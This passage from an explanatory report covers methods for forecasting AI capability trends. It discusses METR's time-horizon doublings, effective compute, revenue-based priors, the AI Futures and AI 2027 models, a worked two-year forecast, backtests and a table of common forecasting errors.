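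Governments or companies could also slow AI deliberately. The AI Futures forecasts leave this out because they assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone using them to predict what will actually happen has to account for the chance of a deliberate slowdown.

### What could prolong or steepen them

Better algorithms let companies get more from the same compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a 95% range of about 1.9 to 37. They also cite estimates that training compute has grown four to five times a year. Multiplying the two gives the growth in effective compute, and on the central estimates algorithms account for a little under half of it. That share would remain if compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace. In Whitfill and colleagues' theory, however, algorithmic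 progress would soon slow too, because there would be too few experiments to sustain it.

AI could speed up this progress by doing part of the research. METR's simpler model assumes that once AI automates a share f of research tasks, people concentrate on the rest and finish the work 1/(1 − f) times as fast. METR put f at 25% to 50% in January 2026, which implies a speed-up of 1.3 to 2 times. If f were 90%, the speed-up would be tenfold.

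Ten times as much labour would raise research output by only about 63% under the middle values of METR's assumptions, because research also needs compute. In the median simulation, AI still automates 99% of AI research by 2032, because compute is also growing quickly.

How much AI already speeds up coding is disputed. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, surveys of Anthropic employees implied that their speed-up from AI rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Forecasters can't yet measure the speed-up well enough to replace a base rate with it, but it is a good reason to allow for faster growth as well as slower.

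Growth in the time horizon could also speed up because long projects are easier to divide than short tasks. Cotra points out that several people can fairly easily split a month-long project, but can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test. If most year-long projects are made up of shorter tasks, a model that can reliably do two weeks' work might manage much longer projects by dividing the work among copies of itself. The measured horizon could then rise very quickly without a similar jump in underlying ability.

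### How forecasters make the adjustment

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) estimates that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year for work that can be done remotely. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But Erdil starts by assuming that revenue growth this fast usually slows as revenue rises. For example, the revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, then doubled at most twice more after 2000, allowing for inflation.

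Erdil therefore expects the growth rate to fall by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 1.4 years and the third takes two, so seven doublings take about 26 years in total. By this report's definition, the trend ends after two doublings, when growth has fallen to 49% of its starting rate. Erdil's median estimate is that remote work will be fully automated in about 20 years, with a 30% chance that it happens within ten.

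The dotcom boom is a single case, chosen because it slowed. But the growth rates of fast-growing software companies also support the prior, since they tend to fall by a third to a half with each doubling of revenue. AI companies have so far been an exception. The AI Futures forecasters report that Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years. They too expect growth to slow, and assume it will be five- to sevenfold.

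A prior about revenue doesn't apply directly to AI ability, because the size of the economy limits revenue. But slower revenue growth would reduce the money available for compute, so a forecaster can use Erdil's prior when estimating compute spending.

The AI Futures Model forecasts when AI companies will reach an "automated coder", an AI they would rather keep than their human software engineers. It estimates the effective compute this requires in three ways, based on the time horizon, company revenue and how much AI speeds up coding. The forecasters trust the estimate based on the coding speed-up most. In a simplified version, Daniel Kokotajlo takes the current speed-up as 2 times, assumes that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and puts the threshold at 20 times. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring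 2028. Starting from METR's speed-up of 1.04 times would move the date to spring 2030.

Kokotajlo is more confident because all three methods gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three methods use the same forecast of effective compute and the same person chose their parameters.

The forecasters also use their own judgement to adjust the model's results. Lifland moves the date later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. A colleague lowers the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Their views also change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

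The group's earlier model, published with the scenario *AI 2027*, shows how a causal story can determine a result. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. A computational physicist who went through the code objected that the modellers had given little justification for the 10% and no uncertainty around it. The physicist fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's data. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. Another reader cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the forecast still peaked in mid-2026, although its median moved to 2035.

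The modellers accepted some of these points and later built a new model, which was still sensitive to the same assumption when it relied on the time horizon. METR found that the parameter controlling whether doublings get easier could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Partly for this reason, the forecasters now rely less on the time horizon. They estimate that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. That is a fairly good result for the scenario, but it doesn't justify the curve.

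### Whether a chart is evidence without a causal account

Some critics go further and argue that a rising trend is no evidence about the future unless someone can explain why it will keep rising. They point out that Anthropic's yearly revenue rate grew about 300-fold in three years, to $30 billion. Six more years at that pace would take it to $2.7 quadrillion, or 24 times world economic output. They also note that investors can't get rich by buying whatever shares rose most in the past three years.

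The revenue example is useful for setting a date by which the trend must end, because at that pace revenue would pass world output in a little over four years. But it is almost no help in predicting the next year or two. Share prices are a poor comparison because investors trade on any pattern they notice, which tends to remove it, whereas trading can't remove a trend in the cost of transistors.

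The hindcasts on 53 technologies are better evidence against the critics. They didn't rely on any explanation of what caused the trends, and they showed no significant bias up to about 11 years ahead. An unexplained trend can therefore be evidence about the future, at least in industries like the ones tested.

Defenders of extrapolation also reply that causal accounts have often been too confident in predicting slow progress. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* asks anyone who predicts a slowdown to show their own model of data centre growth and algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* discusses a 2020 report by Cotra that forecast when human-level AI would arrive, based on the compute it might need. Most of the report's disputed assumptions held up, but its central date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

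Forecasters who follow AI closely have also been surprised by its speed. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, one forecaster describes raising expectations after two strong models, then seeing the next model exceed them again. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored ten of Cotra's forecasts in August and found milestones arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. Mathematics was well ahead of schedule, while organising events and making videos were roughly on schedule.

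These examples are a reason to distrust forecasts of an early slowdown, but they come from a period when the trend did not end, so a forecaster who never predicted a slowdown would have looked accurate throughout.

### A two-year forecast, worked through

The example below forecasts how much the time horizon will grow over the next two years, using METR's estimate that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. It gives growth as a multiple of today's horizon, which METR can no longer measure precisely.

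The trend is three years old if we date it from 2023. The pooled survival formula, with a = 2 and b = 20, gives a 15% chance that it ends within two years, and the Lindy rule gives 40%. Weighting the Lindy figure by the 30% chance that AI is an outlier, and the pooled figure by the other 70%, gives a combined chance of 23%. If, as before, half of this risk comes from inputs and current building plans halve that part, the chance falls to 17%, which leaves an 83% chance that the trend lasts another two years.

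**Growth if it survives.** Two years contain 5.6 doublings, so the time horizon grows 48-fold.

If the trend breaks after one year and growth then continues at a third of its old rate, the time horizon doubles 3.7 times, a 13-fold increase.

**The mixture.** Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities on a logarithmic scale gives 39-fold growth. If g is the yearly growth rate in logarithms and p the chance of an end, the calculation is

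central growth = e^(2g(1 − p/3))

The range around this figure comes from the error formula used in the hindcasts. The forecaster should leave out the formula's adjustment for autocorrelation, which may partly reflect past trend breaks that p already covers. With volatility at 0.46 of the growth rate, the ratio used earlier for the seven-month trend, the 80% range runs from about 4-fold to 340-fold. Most of this width comes from the difficulty of estimating such a fast and variable growth rate from only three years of data. Even with p set to zero, so that the trend cannot end, the range would be 6-fold to 390-fold.

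The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Chance of an end within two years | Central growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 39-fold |
| Prior: Lindy rule alone | 30% | 33-fold |
| Prior: group alone, with half the average hazard | 6% | 44-fold |
| Start date: 2019 | 12% | 12-fold |
| Start date: 2024 | 20% | 200-fold |
| Cause: inputs twice as likely to fail as in the past | 34% | 31-fold |

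The start date matters most by far because it sets the growth rate. The prior and the risk to inputs matter less because even if the trend were certain to break after one year, the break would remove only a third of the growth, measured on a log scale.

Assuming that AI speeds up growth by helping with research would change the estimate much more. If that help raised the growth rate by half, the central estimate would be about 240-fold growth. But growth since 2024 may already include some of that help, so a forecaster who starts the trend in 2024 and then adds a speed-up for AI's help may be counting the same effect twice.

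The prior matters much more over longer periods. Over ten years, without the adjustment for current building plans, the two alternative priors in the table give central growth estimates that differ by a factor of about 150, compared with 1.4 over two years. Forecasters looking two years ahead should therefore focus mostly on the growth rate, while those looking ten years ahead also need a good base rate for how often trends end.

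### Testing the methods on AI's own past

A forecaster can check these methods by using only the data available in 2023, 2024 or 2025 to forecast up to early 2026. The test should include an exponential, a sigmoid, the Lindy rule and a pooled model. The forecaster can measure accuracy by comparing the logarithms of the predicted and actual horizons. The Brier score is a standard measure for the stated probability that the trend survives. It is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the trend survives and 0 if it doesn't. The methods are well calibrated if, over many forecasts, about 80% of outcomes fall inside the 80% ranges.

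It is difficult to test a forecast using only the data available at the time. METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, so test forecasts dated 2023 or 2024 have to use measurements made later. METR has also revised its figures. In January 2026 it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models after raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake then lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. A test that uses the revised data therefore gives the forecaster information nobody had at the time.

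The table shows a rough version of the test. For each date, an exponential runs from GPT-2's horizon of two seconds in 2019 through that of the latest leading model, which was 5 minutes in March 2023, 9 minutes in November 2023 and 110 minutes in April 2025. Each curve predicts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which METR estimated at about 12 hours. The last two columns give the chance that a trend dating from 2019 would last until 2026. The pooled model again uses a = 2 and b = 20.

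| Forecast made in | Exponential's forecast for February 2026 | Lindy rule: trend survives | Pooled model: trend survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.9 hours | 57% | 79% |
| 2024 | 2.2 hours | 71% | 86% |
| 2025 | 5.3 hours | 86% | 93% |

All three exponential forecasts were too low, by factors of 2.3 to 5.6. The error formula would have allowed for misses this large, since they are 1.1 to 1.7 standard deviations. But all three misses depend on the same model's result, so they amount to little more than one test of calibration.

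The trend survived, so the pooled model gets a better Brier score than the Lindy rule from every date. A forecaster who said in 2023 that the trend could not possibly end would have scored better still. When a trend survives, the forecast most confident of its survival always scores best, so one surviving trend can't show which survival rule is right. Forecasters need to include series that ended to test that.

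The sigmoid is hard to test this way because in 2023 the record contained only four leading models, too few to fit a three-parameter curve reliably. The sigmoid published in February 2026 is a better test case, and it failed almost immediately.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They sorted 38 language models by release date, divided them into four groups, and repeatedly fitted six methods to the earlier groups to predict the next. The methods predicted scores on six benchmarks from release dates or training compute, either directly or through a general measure of ability.

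The best method predicted a model's general ability from its release date, then used that ability to predict its benchmark scores. Its typical error for the leading models was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when predicting scores directly from the release date and 11.9 when predicting them directly from compute. This supports forecasting a broad index of ability first, even when the question is about a single test.

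But the study did not include the Lindy rule or a pooled model, and it scored accuracy rather than calibration. It fitted sigmoids successfully because benchmark scores have a known ceiling of 100%, whereas the time horizon has no known ceiling.

A good fit to past data does not replace a test on later data. Nguyen and Fithian improved on METR's estimates and checked the improvement on tasks left out of the fit, but that tests the measurement of each model, not forecasts of later models. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) shows how a good fit can forecast badly, using a toy system that discovers equations. A curve that levels off fitted the full record best. But when the researchers fitted it to the first 100 steps and forecast the next 400, it was less accurate than a simple power law on every run, probably because it placed the levelling-off too early.

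Forecasters can avoid the problem of revised data by publishing forecasts now and scoring them later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, projects that AI ability, measured on the paper's own scale, will rise by 0.55 units a year to about 4.4 by October 2028. A useful set of such forecasts would cover many measures and include the chance that each trend ends.

### Common errors

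Most mistakes in these forecasts leave signs that a reader can check for without rebuilding the model.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Counting a fact twice | Removing one piece of evidence changes both the growth rate and a later adjustment |
| Relying on a short, fast stretch of data | Moving the start date by a year changes the forecast several-fold |
| Letting the curve decide the answer | Very different starting values give nearly the same date |
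| Using too many parameters | Two curves fit the past equally well but soon diverge |
| Treating related methods as independent | They agree closely, but share inputs or one person's guesses |
| Looking for causes in one direction only | Every adjustment makes the forecast earlier, or every one makes it later |
| Testing with revised data | The forecast uses measurements published after its supposed date |
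| Mixing up ability and adoption | A limit on customers or revenue appears as a limit on what AI can do |
| Leaving the trend's end undefined | Two people look at the same slowdown and disagree about whether the forecast failed |
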